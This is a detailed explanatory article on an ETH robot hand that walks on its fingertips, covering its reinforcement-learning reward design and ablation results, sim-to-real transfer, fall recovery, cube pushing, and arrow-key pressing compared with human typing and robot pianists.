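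The energy in a stretched spring follows the same square law, so the researchers picture the objective as a set of springs that pull the fingertips home. These springs, which exist only in the scoring, are soft in the fore-and-aft direction and stiff in the others.

Öz describes the weaker pull as freedom along the direction of travel, and the researchers say nearly the same when they compare their reward with earlier ones. This is accurate when the hand walks forward, but it slightly understates the penalty for walking sideways. *W* does not change when the hand goes sideways, so a sideways displacement is still penalized four times as much as an equal forward one.

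### Lifting the fingers without a timetable

The footprint objective penalises raising a fingertip as much as moving it sideways, so on its own it might favour a hand that drags its fingers along the floor. The researchers therefore added a lift objective, which rewards each fingertip for rising and falling at a preferred rate. That rate increases from once a second at a commanded speed of 2 centimetres per second to 3.5 times a second at 16 centimetres per second. At the top speed the hand would travel about 4.6 centimetres per cycle, so a fingertip needs to swing only about 2.3 centimetres to either side of its place. The footprint penalty for this swing is 0.004 at the extremes.

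To measure the rhythm, the program multiplies the fingertip's vertical speed by e^(−iφ), a number that circles zero at the preferred rate, and keeps a running average of the products over roughly the last 0.3 seconds. If the finger bobs at the preferred rate, the products point in about the same direction and the average is large. At other rates, they point in many directions and mostly cancel out.

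The program uses only the size of this average and ignores its direction, which contains the timing. A finger that lifts early in the cycle can therefore score as well as one that lifts late, and two fingers can lift together or in turn. The policy does not receive φ as an input either. Margolis and Agrawal, in contrast, feed their quadruped's network a clock signal for each foot.

Small lifts are enough to earn the full bonus, which stops growing at a height of about five millimetres for a finger that bobs smoothly twice a second. A finger earns the bonus only in the air, and only if it has touched the ground since the cycle began, so holding one finger up permanently earns nothing. The bonus has its full weight for the first 750 updates and then shrinks to a tenth of that. At that point the researchers also begin to reward turning, so that the policy does not have to learn stepping and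 turning together.

Another term, the direction objective, penalizes a finger in the air for moving against the commanded direction. Fingers on the ground are exempt because they have to move backwards relative to the body to push the hand forwards. The remaining penalties are for rocking, bouncing, effort, jerky output and touching the ground with anything other than a fingertip.

The policy for getting up after a fall has its own reward. The simulated hand starts on its side, loses points while its palm is tilted, and gains them for reaching the height and joint angles of the walking stance.

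### What each part of the reward contributed

To see which terms mattered, the researchers ran an ablation, retraining the policy with parts of the reward left out. The seven rewards they compared included the full version and versions without the footprint objective, without the lift objective, without the direction objective, and without either lift or direction.

The other two adapt a reward that the Isaac Lab simulator includes for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. It penalizes a tilted body and rewards the feet for time spent in the air. According to Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, a guide to training robot legs, designers use the air-time reward to discourage shuffling.

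The ANYmal reward with its original settings would have been an unfairly weak baseline, so the researchers tuned the second copy for the hand. They tried 24 random settings on two seeds (numbers that fix a training program's random choices), then ran the best three on six new seeds. The winning version gave four times the original reward for time in the air and halved the penalty for tilt.

Training results vary by chance, so the researchers trained each of the seven versions with the same twelve seeds. They scored each trained policy over 256 episodes on flat ground, mainly by its progress in the commanded direction.

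The full reward probably made the hand faster than the tuned quadruped reward did, but the gain was modest. The hand was on average 0.65 centimetres per second faster (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 1.02), and it was faster in ten of the twelve seeds. After a minute it would be 39 centimetres ahead, about twice its own length. If the program drew its commands evenly from the training range, the average commanded speed was about 12 centimetres per second, so the gain was about a twentieth of that.

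Removing the footprint objective slowed the hand by 0.79 centimetres per second, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.19. This is slightly more than the lead over the tuned quadruped reward, so the footprint objective seems to account for that lead. The lift and direction objectives showed no independent benefit for speed, whether the researchers removed one or both. Without the direction objective, the share of episodes in which the hand used all five fingers rose by 0.31, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.52. The researchers kept the direction objective in the published reward because they had trained the policies for the real hand with it.

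The researchers counted an episode as using all five fingers if each fingertip touched down at least three times and spent at least 5 percent of the episode on the ground. The tuned quadruped reward produced more such episodes on average than the full ETH reward, although the difference was uncertain.

The count was misleading, however, because a finger can pass both tests while standing on the back of its tip, where a person has a nail. The hand stood on its nails more with the tuned quadruped reward in all twelve seeds. When the researchers excluded contacts tilted more than 64 degrees towards the nail, the ranking reversed, and the share of episodes with all five fingers in use was 0.35 higher with the ETH reward (interval 0.18 to 0.53).

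One fault of the footprint objective is that adding it to the reward tilted the average contact 8.8 degrees further towards the nail. One likely reason is that the formula includes each fingertip's position but not its orientation, so a fingertip can be in the right place but turned the wrong way.

Doubling the weight on the objective helped in some respects. The hand used all five fingers more often, and the worst-placed fingertip spent more of its contact time off the nail. At 3.3 times the original weight, five-finger use declined. The weight of −30 that the researchers used on the real hand was therefore probably not the best, at least in the simulator.

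All these comparisons took place in simulation. Only the full ETH reward, with extra training, has been tested on the real hand. Simulator inaccuracies could easily be large enough to eliminate a lead of 0.65 centimetres per second.

The baseline is flawed too. Six of the twelve seeds in its reported results were also used to select it, so its score is probably a little too good, which works against the researchers' own claim. The ETH weights came from the earlier work on hardware, and the researchers did not retune them for the comparison. They do not report how many settings they had tried by then.

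The experiment also used the same levelled directions in all seven versions, so it didn't measure how much they helped. It didn't test a timetable either. The researchers contrast their approach with rewards like the one in *Walk These Ways*, but the ANYmal reward they tested against does not prescribe when each foot should step. A good timetable for five unequal fingers might do better or worse than the footprint objective, but nobody has reported trying one on this hand.

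## How the learned skills carried over to the real hand

Kazemipour and colleagues trained all the hand's skills in a simulator and then ran the learned policies on the real hand, a process called sim-to-real transfer.

Roboticists call the mismatch between simulator and world the reality gap. In a survey of the subject, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the performance gap, which compares how well the same policy does in the two places:

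performance gap = | score in simulation − score on the robot |.

If a policy gets up from 90 percent of simulated falls and 60 percent of real ones, its performance gap is 30 points. This gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. If the simulated floor is the wrong colour, for example, a policy without a camera will walk just as well. But a small error in something the policy relies on can make it fail on the real hand.

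The ETH researchers used both of the methods that *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes for improving transfer. They measured the robot and corrected the simulator, and they varied the simulator during training so that the policy would learn to cope with errors.

### Measuring the real hand

The largest correction to the simulation was to joint stiffness. A simulated position controller works roughly like a spring that pulls a joint towards its target angle, and stiffness is the force of that pull for each degree of error. The researchers drove finger joints back and forth at a range of frequencies and compared the motion with the simulator's. The real joints were 15 to 22 times as stiff as those in the uncorrected model, averaging 18.7 times.

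If the hand's weight pushes a real joint half a degree away from its target, the same load would push the joint in the uncorrected model about nine degrees away. A policy trained in that model would learn to aim about nine degrees too far to compensate for the sag. The real finger would hardly sag, so it would move almost all the way to the exaggerated target and tip the hand.

The sweeps covered the two outer joints of the fingers. Kazemipour and colleagues don't describe similar sweeps for the knuckles, so the correction there may be less certain.

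To measure friction, the researchers pulled a loaded fingertip across a surface three times. The coefficient of sliding friction is the force needed to keep the fingertip moving, divided by the force pressing it down. It averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. A fingertip carrying a fifth of the hand's weight, 1.6 newtons, therefore keeps sliding under a sideways push of about 1.4 newtons. If the simulated fingertips gripped much better than this, the policy could learn to push off too hard, and the real fingers would slide backwards without moving the hand far. If they gripped too little, it would learn unnecessarily cautious steps.

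The real hand also takes about 19 milliseconds to respond to a command. This is nearly one control step, so the simulator delays every command by one step. At its measured top speed of about 160 degrees a second, a joint moves three degrees in that time. Without the simulated delay, a policy would be trained on corrections that show up in the next sensor reading. On the real hand they would show up later, so the policy would correct again and overshoot, and repeated overshooting can make a robot shake.

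The last correction concerns the 3-hertz filter that smooths the joint targets. At the hand's highest commanded speed, the reward favours 3.5 steps a second, which is above the filter's cutoff. If the filter is of the simplest type, a swing at that rate comes out at

1 / √(1 + (3.5/3)²) ≈ 0.65

of its commanded size, and about 39 milliseconds late. To get a two-centimetre swing, the policy has to ask for roughly three centimetres. A policy trained without the filter would ask for two and get 1.3. Aljalbout and colleagues list hidden filters in a manufacturer's firmware as a common source of trouble, though the ETH researchers at least knew about this one.

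Kazemipour and colleagues did not test the real hand without these corrections. The closest evidence comes from another ETH laboratory. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) trained three policies for the 53-kilogram ANYmal quadruped and commanded each to walk forward at one metre per second. The policy trained without a model of the motors lost control after about three seconds, and a crane caught the robot. The other two, trained with motor models, walked at about 0.85 metres per second. The failed policy could still turn the robot on command, so an inaccurate simulator may ruin one skill but leave another usable.

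Bjelonic and colleagues calibrated their simulator by hanging the robot in the air and recording its swinging legs for about 20 seconds. They replayed the commands on 4,096 simulated copies, each with different values for the joints' inertia, damping, friction and angle offset, and for the overall delay. A search program adjusted these values until the simulated joints followed nearly the same paths as the real ones. The estimated delay was 7.5 milliseconds, well under half of the hand's delay.

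They also used this method on two robot hands, so it would probably work on the WUJI hand. It would also estimate the joints' damping, which Kazemipour and colleagues do not list among the quantities they measured. Damping is the resistance that makes a swinging joint settle, and an error in it can cause shaking.

### Varying the simulator during training

Measurements from three pulls of a fingertip cannot account for every floor, and the real hand's parts are never positioned exactly as they are in the computer model. The researchers therefore used domain randomization, which varies the physical properties of the simulated hands during training. A policy scores well only if it can make most of these simulated hands walk.

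Fingertip friction ranged from 0.30 to 1.30, much wider than the measured range of 0.80 to 0.97. At 0.30, a fingertip slides under about a third of the sideways force it could resist at 0.88. The wide range was sensible because the hand would later walk on tile, grass and metal grating. The strength of the joint controllers varied by up to 22 percent above or below the calibrated values.

The researchers also shifted the centre of mass of the 80-gram module by up to 10 millimetres horizontally and 15 vertically. The module is a tenth of the robot's mass, so a 10-millimetre shift moves the whole hand's centre of mass by only about one millimetre. They varied the mass and balance of the much heavier palm too.

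Each simulated hand's motion sensor also had a different bias, a constant error in its readings. A sensor mounted two degrees crooked, for example, reports a two-degree lean when the hand is level. A policy trained only on perfect readings would "correct" this lean and tilt the hand. To work across all the simulated hands, the policy has to learn movements that tolerate a small error.

Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) describe a drawback of randomization in their review, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*. The policy learns a compromise for many robots, so it may work less well on the actual robot than a policy trained specifically for it. Long, forceful steps are risky if a simulated hand might be standing on something slippery, even though the real hand could perhaps manage them on a rubber mat.

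Bjelonic and colleagues avoided much of this drawback. They still varied the ground's friction and gave ANYmal random pushes, but they trusted their measurements of its joints and kept those values fixed. ANYmal learned to walk with straighter knees and used 32 percent less energy over the same distance than with an earlier method. The ETH hand might also benefit from narrower ranges, at least on familiar floors, but Kazemipour and colleagues did not compare different ranges.

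A third option is to let a policy adapt on the real robot, as the title of *HandelBot* (2026) describes for robotic piano playing.

### Walking, drifting and turning

The researchers' video shows the hand walking on all 14 surfaces, and they call these runs a qualitative demonstration. They don't report how far it walked on each surface, how often it fell or whether any attempts failed. The runs show that the hand can walk on gravel, but Öz cautions that they don't establish how consistently it would handle unfamiliar terrain.

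The measured runs took place on a mat 1.3 metres long, and an overhead camera recorded the hand's path but did not guide it. Over 21 paths, the hand averaged 0.093 metres per second, which would take it the length of the mat in about 14 seconds. (Фокин first gives the speed as a maximum and later, correctly, as an average.) The simulated speeds in the paper are averages over a different mix of commands, so comparing them with the real hand's speed would not fairly measure the gap in walking performance.

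The low speed probably made the transfer easier. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend slow movements because they reduce the effect of errors in modelling motors and delays. Frey and colleagues point out that non-backdrivable joints limit fast, dynamic movement. The WUJI hand has such joints, so it would be poorly suited to running. But it weighs only 818 grams and takes steps of a few centimetres, so it has little impact to absorb.

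Without a steering command, the hand turned right by about 6 degrees a second as it walked. At its average speed, it would complete a circle with a radius of about 90 centimetres in one minute. The drift was the same whichever way the hand faced at the start, so a sloping floor is an unlikely cause. The researchers don't explain the drift, but obvious possible causes are the hand's asymmetric shape and a small difference between the real joints and the simulated ones.

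A constant steering correction made the hand's path nearly straight, but its turning was still uneven. As the researchers commanded faster turns, the hand turned right faster, but its left turns sped up only to a point.

For a further test, the researchers added a simple heading controller. It reads the hand's direction from the motion sensor and calculates a turning command, with left counted as positive:

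command = gain × (target heading − current heading) + offset.

The offset is a constant left turn that cancels the drift. The controller also keeps the command within the range used in training, about 26 degrees a second in either direction.

The hand was commanded to change its heading five times. A change counted as successful if the hand's direction, averaged over each stride, stayed within five degrees of the target for one second. The hand succeeded at turns of 15 degrees to the left and 15 and 30 degrees to the right, but its 30-degree left turns fell short.

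Correcting for the drift uses up part of the range available for turning left. As an example with invented settings, suppose the gain is 1 per second and the offset is 6 degrees a second. For a 30-degree right turn, the command starts at −30 + 6 = −24 degrees a second, which is within the limit of 26. For a 30-degree left turn, it starts at 30 + 6 = 36, so the controller has to cut it to 26. A 15-degree left turn needs only 21.

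Kazemipour and colleagues attribute the failed left turns to this limit. But a limit on the command alone should only slow a turn, since the required command shrinks as the hand approaches its target. The levelling-off of left turns probably contributed, and the short mat may have too. A person with a gamepad can compensate by steering early, but a hand sent into a narrow opening may not have room to do that.

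### Getting up after a fall

Fall recovery allows a more direct comparison, because the researchers counted successes in both the simulator and the laboratory. The simulated hand got up in 28 of 32 attempts (87.5 percent), typically in about six seconds. The real hand got up in 21 of 25 (84 percent), only 3.5 percentage points lower.

Each attempt on the real hand began with it lying on its side, fingers curled and motors off. The recovery policy then raised it without help. Once the hand had stayed within 10 degrees of its normal posture for half a second, without rotating too quickly, a separate program took over and moved the joints smoothly into the walking stance over 1.5 seconds. The handover is needed because the recovery policy keeps moving the fingers even after the hand is upright.

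The success rates are similar, but the reported failures differ. In the four failed simulations, the program that checks for an upright posture did not respond within 20 seconds. In the four real failures, the fingers caught on one another and the hand stalled. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a success rate can hide such differences. They also note that simulators often simplify a robot's shape, which can lead to unexpected collisions between its own parts. That may have happened here, since a simulated finger with smooth, simplified surfaces could slide past another where a real one would snag.

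With so few trials, the percentages are also imprecise. If the researchers repeated the 25 attempts, they might easily get 19 successes or 23. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this kind of chance creates. Suppose the hand's true success rate is *p*, meaning the rate it would reach over a huge number of attempts. In *n* attempts, the observed rate will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which statisticians call the standard error. A common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every value of *p* that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. For the hand, these are the values for which

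|0.84 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/25).

If the true rate were 65.4 percent, the standard error would be 9.5 points, and 1.96 times that is 18.6. A result of 84 percent would be about as far from the true rate as the method allows. The same calculation gives an upper end of 93.6 percent, so the interval runs from roughly 65 to 94 percent. About 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true rate, which is why they are called 95 percent intervals.

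The interval for the simulated attempts is 72 to 95 percent. It overlaps so much with the real hand's interval that the real hand could be noticeably worse than the simulated one, or slightly better. The data also don't show that one side is harder to get up from. The hand recovered from 11 of 14 falls on its thumb side and 10 of 11 on its wrist side, but the intervals, 52 to 92 percent and 62 to 98 percent, overlap widely.

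The interval only covers chance variation in repeated trials of the same kind. It doesn't account for a second WUJI hand with looser gears, months of wear on the same hand, a carpeted floor, or a laboratory where someone else arranges the falls. More trials on the first hand would narrow the interval without testing any of these conditions.

Evidence from other robots about such changes is mixed. Bjelonic and colleagues could use one set of calibrated values for different ANYmal robots, though they expected small errors from wear and firmware changes. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) found that even small shifts between learning and deployment can make policies considerably worse.

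Recent work on humanoids offers a comparison for the hand's 84 percent. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to get up from beneath obstacles. Their method resembles the ETH one, with 4,096 parallel simulations, PPO, randomized physics and a policy that relies on proprioception. The robot succeeded in 98.6 percent of simulated trials under loose plates and in 95 of 150 real attempts (63 percent).

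That 35-point drop is ten times the hand's, but Lu and colleagues tested the real robot under furniture and piles of objects that it had not encountered in training. The hand's real falls were much like its simulated ones. Lu and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence of how a policy copes with new situations. It is also more precise, because 150 attempts give an interval of about 55 to 71 percent, little more than half as wide as the hand's.

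*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports that another humanoid, the Unitree H1-2, got up in 10 of 10 attempts. The confidence interval is still 72 to 100 percent, so this result doesn't prove that the humanoid is more reliable than the hand. In three attempts, the robot's joints began to shake after it stood up, and the researchers intervened for safety. They attributed the shaking to a mismatch in damping between the simulator and the robot.

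The ETH hand needs one policy for walking and another for getting up. In July 2026, Frey and colleagues still listed combining several skills in one policy as an open problem. By October, *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had reported a single policy that let a real G1 climb stairs and ladders, crawl, sit down and stand up from the ground. Unlike the hand, that robot senses the terrain around it. The hand's transfer results are respectable for a new type of body, but legged robots in general can already do far more.

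### Pushing a cube

Vision errors can also spoil the transfer in cube pushing. To keep the vision task simple, the researchers gave the policy positions and speeds from the overhead camera instead of images. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that realistic camera images are hard to simulate and that simpler descriptions of a scene usually transfer better.

The simulated camera was deliberately imperfect. It updated 60 times a second, delivered its measurements one to three control steps late, lost 3 percent of them and added position errors of about 2 millimetres. Three control steps take 60 milliseconds, and at its average walking speed the hand travels more than half a centimetre in that time. A policy trained with instant, exact positions might therefore reach for the cube's old position.

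The real four-centimetre cube weighed 41.4 grams, about a twentieth of the hand's weight. Using a single policy, the hand walked up to the cube and pushed it to targets 10 to 40 centimetres away. The researchers counted a delivery when the cube came within 2 centimetres of the target and then stayed within 5 centimetres for one second. The hand kept pushing during that second, so the cube could move away again.

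In the 15 deliveries shown, the cube ended up an average of 17 millimetres from the target, with errors ranging from 5 to 37 millimetres. The average error is less than half the cube's width, which is fairly accurate for a hand that has to balance on the same fingers it uses to move the cube.

Kazemipour and colleagues present the 15 deliveries as a demonstration and don't say how many attempts they made, so we can't calculate a success rate. The average error also excludes any misses of more than 5 centimetres, because a cube that finished that far from its target would not have counted as delivered.

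## Typing: what the hand did at the keyboard

Unlike the cube-pushing policy, the keyboard policy does not get object positions from an overhead camera. Kazemipour and colleagues used the keyboard to test whether the hand could work a control whose location was known in advance, and a person made sure the keys were where the policy needed them.

The operator puts the keyboard next to the standing hand, has the hand make a few trial presses, and shifts the keyboard until the finger lands on the right keys. The operator then commands the hand to press one of the four arrow keys. The hand presses it and waits for the next command.

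The policy receives each command as four numbers, one for each arrow key. For Up, the number for that key is 1 and the others are 0. Between commands, all four are 0. Each command selects one of four press locations that the policy learned in the simulator.

The policy also gets the position of the pressing fingertip relative to the palm, as three coordinates. No sensor measures this position. The software works it out from the joint angles and the lengths of the finger's segments, a calculation that roboticists call forward kinematics. For a simplified finger with two segments of lengths *a* and *b*, bending in one plane at angles α and β, the fingertip is at

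*x* = *a* cos α + *b* cos(α + β), *y* = *a* sin α + *b* sin(α + β).

With invented lengths of 5 and 4 centimetres and angles of 30 and 40 degrees, the fingertip is about 8.5 centimetres from the knuckle. An error of one degree in the knuckle angle moves the fingertip by about 1.5 millimetres, which is tolerable on a keyboard with the usual key spacing of 19 millimetres.

These seven numbers and the 46 that every ETH policy receives make 53 per control step. With a history of eight samples, the network receives 424 numbers. The inputs have room for only one pressing fingertip, which suggests the same finger presses all four keys.

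### Rewards for a single press

In training, the policy earned points for moving the fingertip towards the requested key, pushing the key further down, triggering it, and keeping the other fingertips on the ground. A simpler reward for correct keystrokes alone would have given the training program very few successes to learn from, because an untrained finger almost never hits the requested key by chance. The points for approaching and pressing deeper let the policy improve long before its first success.

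The policy lost points for pressing a wrong key, for touching the keys with any other part of the hand, and for losing its stance. Without the first two penalties, it might have learned to sweep across several keys at once or leaned on the keyboard for extra support.

### Why a small slip goes unnoticed

If the hand slips five millimetres to the left between two commands, its joint angles don't change, so the fingertip's calculated position relative to the palm doesn't either. Gravity still points the same way, and the hand's rotation speed is back to zero once the slip is over. The policy therefore receives the same inputs as if the hand had never moved and commands the same movement, so the finger lands five millimetres off target.

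A small turn is almost as hard to detect. The motion sensor measures the turn while it happens, but the policy's history covers only the last 0.14 seconds, and gravity doesn't change direction relative to a level hand that turns on the spot. If the fingertip is ten centimetres from the centre of the turn, a turn of three degrees moves it by about five millimetres.

The policy can correct for tilt, because a tilted palm changes the measured direction of gravity. But if the hand slides or turns too far, a person has to realign the keyboard. The researchers suggest that a vision system could do this in future.

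Nor did the policy receive the keyboard's USB signals, so it had no direct way to learn that it had hit a wrong key.

### The 32 commands

In the reported test, the operator issued 32 commands in mixed order over 72.5 seconds, without realigning the keyboard. The researchers counted a press of the requested key as correct, and a wrong key or a timeout as a failure. The hand got 29 of the 32 right (91 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 76 to 97 percent).

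This result comes from one sequence. Kazemipour and colleagues write that an operator aligned the keyboard before each block of tests, so there may well have been other sequences, but they give no overall total. The reader can't tell whether this sequence was typical or one of the better ones.

The median delay between a command and a correct keystroke was 0.25 seconds, including the time the computer took to register the key. The policy makes about 12 decisions in that time. Each decision can move a joint's target by at most 0.028 radians, for a total of about 20 degrees, so the finger has to start close to the keys.

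The hand never tilted by more than 7.7 degrees. The fall-recovery program would still count that as upright, because its limit is ten degrees, but a tilt that size can move a fingertip considerably. If the pressing fingertip is ten centimetres from the line around which the hand tilts, 7.7 degrees raises or lowers it by 13 millimetres, several times the distance a key travels. A policy that ignored tilt could easily miss the key or press much too hard.

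### Three misses on the same key

All three failures followed an Up command, and each time the finger pressed Right Shift, the key next to Up, so the misses were probably not random.

The researchers don't give the number of commands for each arrow, but suppose there were eight. There are 4,960 ways to choose three commands out of 32, and 56 ways to choose three out of the eight for one particular arrow. If every command was equally likely to fail, the chance that all three failures would involve the same arrow is

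4 × 56 / 4,960 ≈ 0.045,

or about one in 22. The misses also all landed on the same wrong key. If a miss could land on any of three neighbouring keys with equal probability, the chance of that is another 1 in 9, which makes about one in 200 for the whole pattern.

The researchers think a consistent offset in where the finger landed, too close to Right Shift, would explain the failures. Such an offset would not necessarily spoil every press. Suppose the border between the two keys is 9.5 millimetres from the centre of Up, and the finger's landing points have a standard deviation of 3 millimetres. If the average landing point is at the centre of Up, the finger crosses the border about once in 1,300 presses. If the average is 8 millimetres closer to Right Shift, the finger crosses the border in 31 percent of presses, or two or three misses in eight.

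The offset was probably specific to Up. On most keyboards, Right Shift is to the left of Up, and Down and Right also have keys immediately to their left. If the whole hand had slipped that far left, Down and Right commands should have failed too, but none did. More likely, the learned location for Up was slightly wrong, or the real finger didn't reach it as accurately as the simulated one.

An offset is also easier to fix than random scatter. Moving one press location by a few millimetres might have prevented all three failures, whereas reducing scatter requires a steadier hand.

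### Whether pressing arrow keys is typing

The subheading describes the robot as typing, but DeGeurin writes more cautiously below it that the robot can "tap keyboard keys". The two descriptions mean the same thing unless typing involves more than pressing keys.

Psychologists often describe typing as two linked processes. *Typing expertise in a large student population* (Pinet, Zielinski and colleagues, 2022) summarizes an influential account in which an outer loop retrieves words from memory and an inner loop strikes the corresponding keys. The inner loop is automatic in experts, while novices are thought to rely on working memory all the way from planning a word to pressing its keys.

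In the ETH test, the operator did all of the outer loop and some of the inner one. A typist who wants to write "cat" has to turn the word into C, A and T, then find and press those keys. The ETH operator named each key, so the hand only had to make the last movement.

That alone does not rule out typing, because typists don't always choose their own words. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) studied transcription typing, in which people copy an existing text. They count finger movements, keypresses and any strategy for finding the keys as part of this task, but not composing the text. A child who presses letters as a parent spells out a word is arguably typing too.

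Beckendorf is right that the ETH hand cannot operate a keyboard by itself, since it has neither a camera nor a sense of touch. A camera could help, but touch sensors might also let it find the keys. A touch typist can work in a dark room by feeling the keys. Most keyboards have small ridges on F and J that show where to put the index fingers, and a typist can feel when a finger lands off centre on the edge of a key. *Errors in Imagined and Executed Typing* describes an experiment with a group of ten-finger typists who could all type without looking at the keyboard.

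The number of fingers matters even less. The other group in the same experiment, the hunt-and-peck typists, used at most two fingers on each hand. Someone using a single finger is certainly typing, though probably even more slowly.

A machine could have a solenoid, an electromagnet that pushes a pin, above every key of a keyboard. When a computer sent it a letter, the matching pin would press the key. The machine would have no fingers and couldn't find a key, and a person would have to line it up as carefully as the ETH keyboard. Many people would still say that it types, because the result is text. If it had only four solenoids, one above each arrow key, it would move a cursor. Hardly anybody would call that typing, or say that a person scrolling through a document with the arrow keys is typing.

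A reasonable definition of typing is producing text by pressing the keys for its characters. The ETH hand pressed arrow keys on command, but it did not type in this sense because arrow keys don't produce characters.

Distinguishing typing from pressing arrow keys may seem pedantic, since letter keys are the same kind of switch. If the researchers trained the policy on 30 press locations instead of four, the hand could type a sentence as the operator spelled it out.

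Going from four keys to 30 would be difficult. At the usual spacing, the four arrow keys fit into an area about 6 centimetres wide and 4 centimetres deep, while the top row of letters alone is 19 centimetres wide. That is roughly the length of the whole hand, and one finger of a standing hand probably can't reach from Q to P. The policy could use several fingers, but it would have to learn to balance the hand with each of them off the ground. The hand could instead step sideways along the keyboard, but it would then lose the alignment that the operator had set up, and it can't measure how far it has moved.

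Typing without supervision also involves correcting mistakes. Dhakal and colleagues count presses of Backspace and Delete as one of their standard measures, because people fix many of their errors while typing. To correct its own errors, the ETH hand would need a policy that receives the keystrokes and compares them with the intended text.

### The hand's pace and human typing speeds

The hand received 32 commands in 72.5 seconds, or about 26 a minute. Dhakal and colleagues follow the usual convention that five characters make a word. If every command had been for a letter, the pace would have been about five words a minute.

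This number depends more on the operator's pace than on the hand's speed. A command came every 2.3 seconds on average, but a typical correct press registered after 0.25 seconds. The finger also has to lift, and the hand may need to steady itself before the next press. Kazemipour and colleagues don't report how long that takes or how quickly the hand could type if commands came faster.

Even so, the hand would have to type much faster to match people. Dhakal and colleagues had about 169,000 volunteers copy 15 sentences online, and they averaged 52 words a minute. The slowest tenth typed fewer than about 26 words a minute, and the fastest tenth more than about 78. The volunteers came from a website for testing or improving typing, and 72 percent had taken a typing course, so they may have been faster than the general public. Aalto University's press release about the study, *The traits of fast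 typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*, gives a range of 30 to 60 words a minute for most computer users.

Typing on a phone may be a fairer comparison, since people mostly use one or two fingers. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues measured an average of 36 words a minute among 37,370 volunteers, about seven times the pace of the ETH test.

The hand's delay of 0.25 seconds is close to the 0.23 seconds between keypresses for a person typing 52 words a minute, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure includes releasing one key and moving to the next, while the hand's delay ends when the key goes down. Many typists also press the next key before releasing the last one, which a single finger can't do.

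The hand was also less accurate than trained typists. Dhakal and colleagues cite typewriter-era studies in which typists who were not allowed to correct mistakes had error rates of 1.0 to 3.2 percent. The hand failed on 9.4 percent of its commands, with only four keys to choose from. If it pressed letters with the same reliability and its errors were independent, it would type a five-letter word correctly 61 percent of the time (0.906⁵). The errors in the test were clearly not independent, so the success rate for a real word might be higher or lower, depending on its letters.

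### Other robot hands that press keys

A prosthetic hand called DigiArm has come closer to typing. Zadok, Naamani and colleagues (2026, *DigiArm*) designed it for keyboards and pianos, and it costs about $250 to build. Eleven able-bodied people wore it strapped beneath their own arm. A motion-capture system tracked reflective markers on each wearer's hand, and the prosthesis copied the hand's movements. In each session, the wearer typed a sentence of three to five words or played six to eight notes.

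DigiArm produced real text, but the wearer read the sentence, found the keys, moved the arm and chose the finger. The wearers mostly used the index finger, but nearly always used the thumb for the space bar. Zadok and colleagues measured how much the wearers had to move their elbows and wrists to reach the keys, but they give no typing speed. The ETH hand did more of the aiming itself, since its operator only named a key and the policy determined how to move the finger there.

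Robot pianists have many more keys to deal with than the ETH hand, and they have to press them at the right moment. The usual measure of their accuracy is the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of pressed keys that were correct, and recall is the share of required keys that the robot pressed. A robot that pressed every key on the piano would have perfect recall but very low precision, so its score would be low.

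The most ambitious of these piano-playing systems works only in simulation. In *Dexterous Robotic Piano Playing at Scale*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained more than 2,000 policies, each on its own piece of music, and used their movements to train a single policy called OmniPianist. It can play nearly a thousand pieces with two hands on a full 88-key keyboard. On 100 pieces that were not in its training data, its average F1 score was 0.55, below the score of about 0.75 that Chen and colleagues consider reasonable.

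OmniPianist receives two inputs that would be useful to the ETH hand. One is the state of every piano key, which shows a wrong note at once. The other is the music for the next ten time steps, which lets it move a finger towards a key before the note is due. The ETH policy receives a command only when the operator issues it, so it cannot prepare. Dhakal and colleagues cite an earlier motion-tracking study in which preparing keypresses in advance was one of the habits that predicted fast typing.

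*HandelBot*, from March 2026, describes a real robot that plays the piano with two hands, each attached to a robot arm. The arms follow a script to move the hands to the right part of the keyboard, and three fingers on each hand press the keys. The robot played simplified versions, 16 to 33 seconds long, of five well-known pieces, including "Twinkle Twinkle" and "Für Elise".

Its policies learned in a simulator, as the ETH hand's did, but they transferred badly to the real piano. The fingers often overshot the keys, or pressed too hard and got stuck. So the researchers had the robot practise on the real piano, whose electronic output reports which notes it has played. They started with a simple correction for each finger:

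- if the finger played too low a note, move it to the right by a small amount δ;
- if it played too high a note, move it to the left by δ.

The robot played the piece again after each round of corrections, and δ shrank each time so that the fingers settled over their keys instead of jumping back and forth. A second stage used reinforcement learning on the real piano to add small adjustments to the corrected movements. It could also fix problems that a sideways correction cannot, such as a finger that never pushes its key down. After both stages, the robot's F1 scores were 1.8 times as high as with direct transfer from the simulator. Practice took about 30 minutes for each of the two shortest pieces and about an hour for each of the others.

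The ETH hand's three misses look like errors that the first stage corrects. The finger landed on the key beside its target, and the USB signals showed which key. A program could have used those signals to move the press location for Up a little to the right after each miss. This would have needed no new hardware, because the researchers already collected the signals for scoring.

The ETH policy did well to press the right key so often without any practice on the real keyboard. But its four targets stayed in fixed places and the operator waited between commands, so the result doesn't show that it is better than the piano policies. HandelBot, for example, had to hit a changing series of keys on time with both hands.

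The piano robots and DigiArm also had an advantage over the ETH hand, because they did not have to stand on their own fingers. Robot arms carried HandelBot's hands, OmniPianist's hands had movable forearms in the simulator, and DigiArm's wearers held it up. Pressing too hard may get one of HandelBot's fingers stuck on a key, but it may tip the whole ETH hand over. The seller lists the force of one fingertip as 15 newtons, almost twice the hand's weight. The policy has no force sensor, so it has to keep each press gentle through the joint angles alone.

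## Playing a video game: who saw, who decided and who pressed

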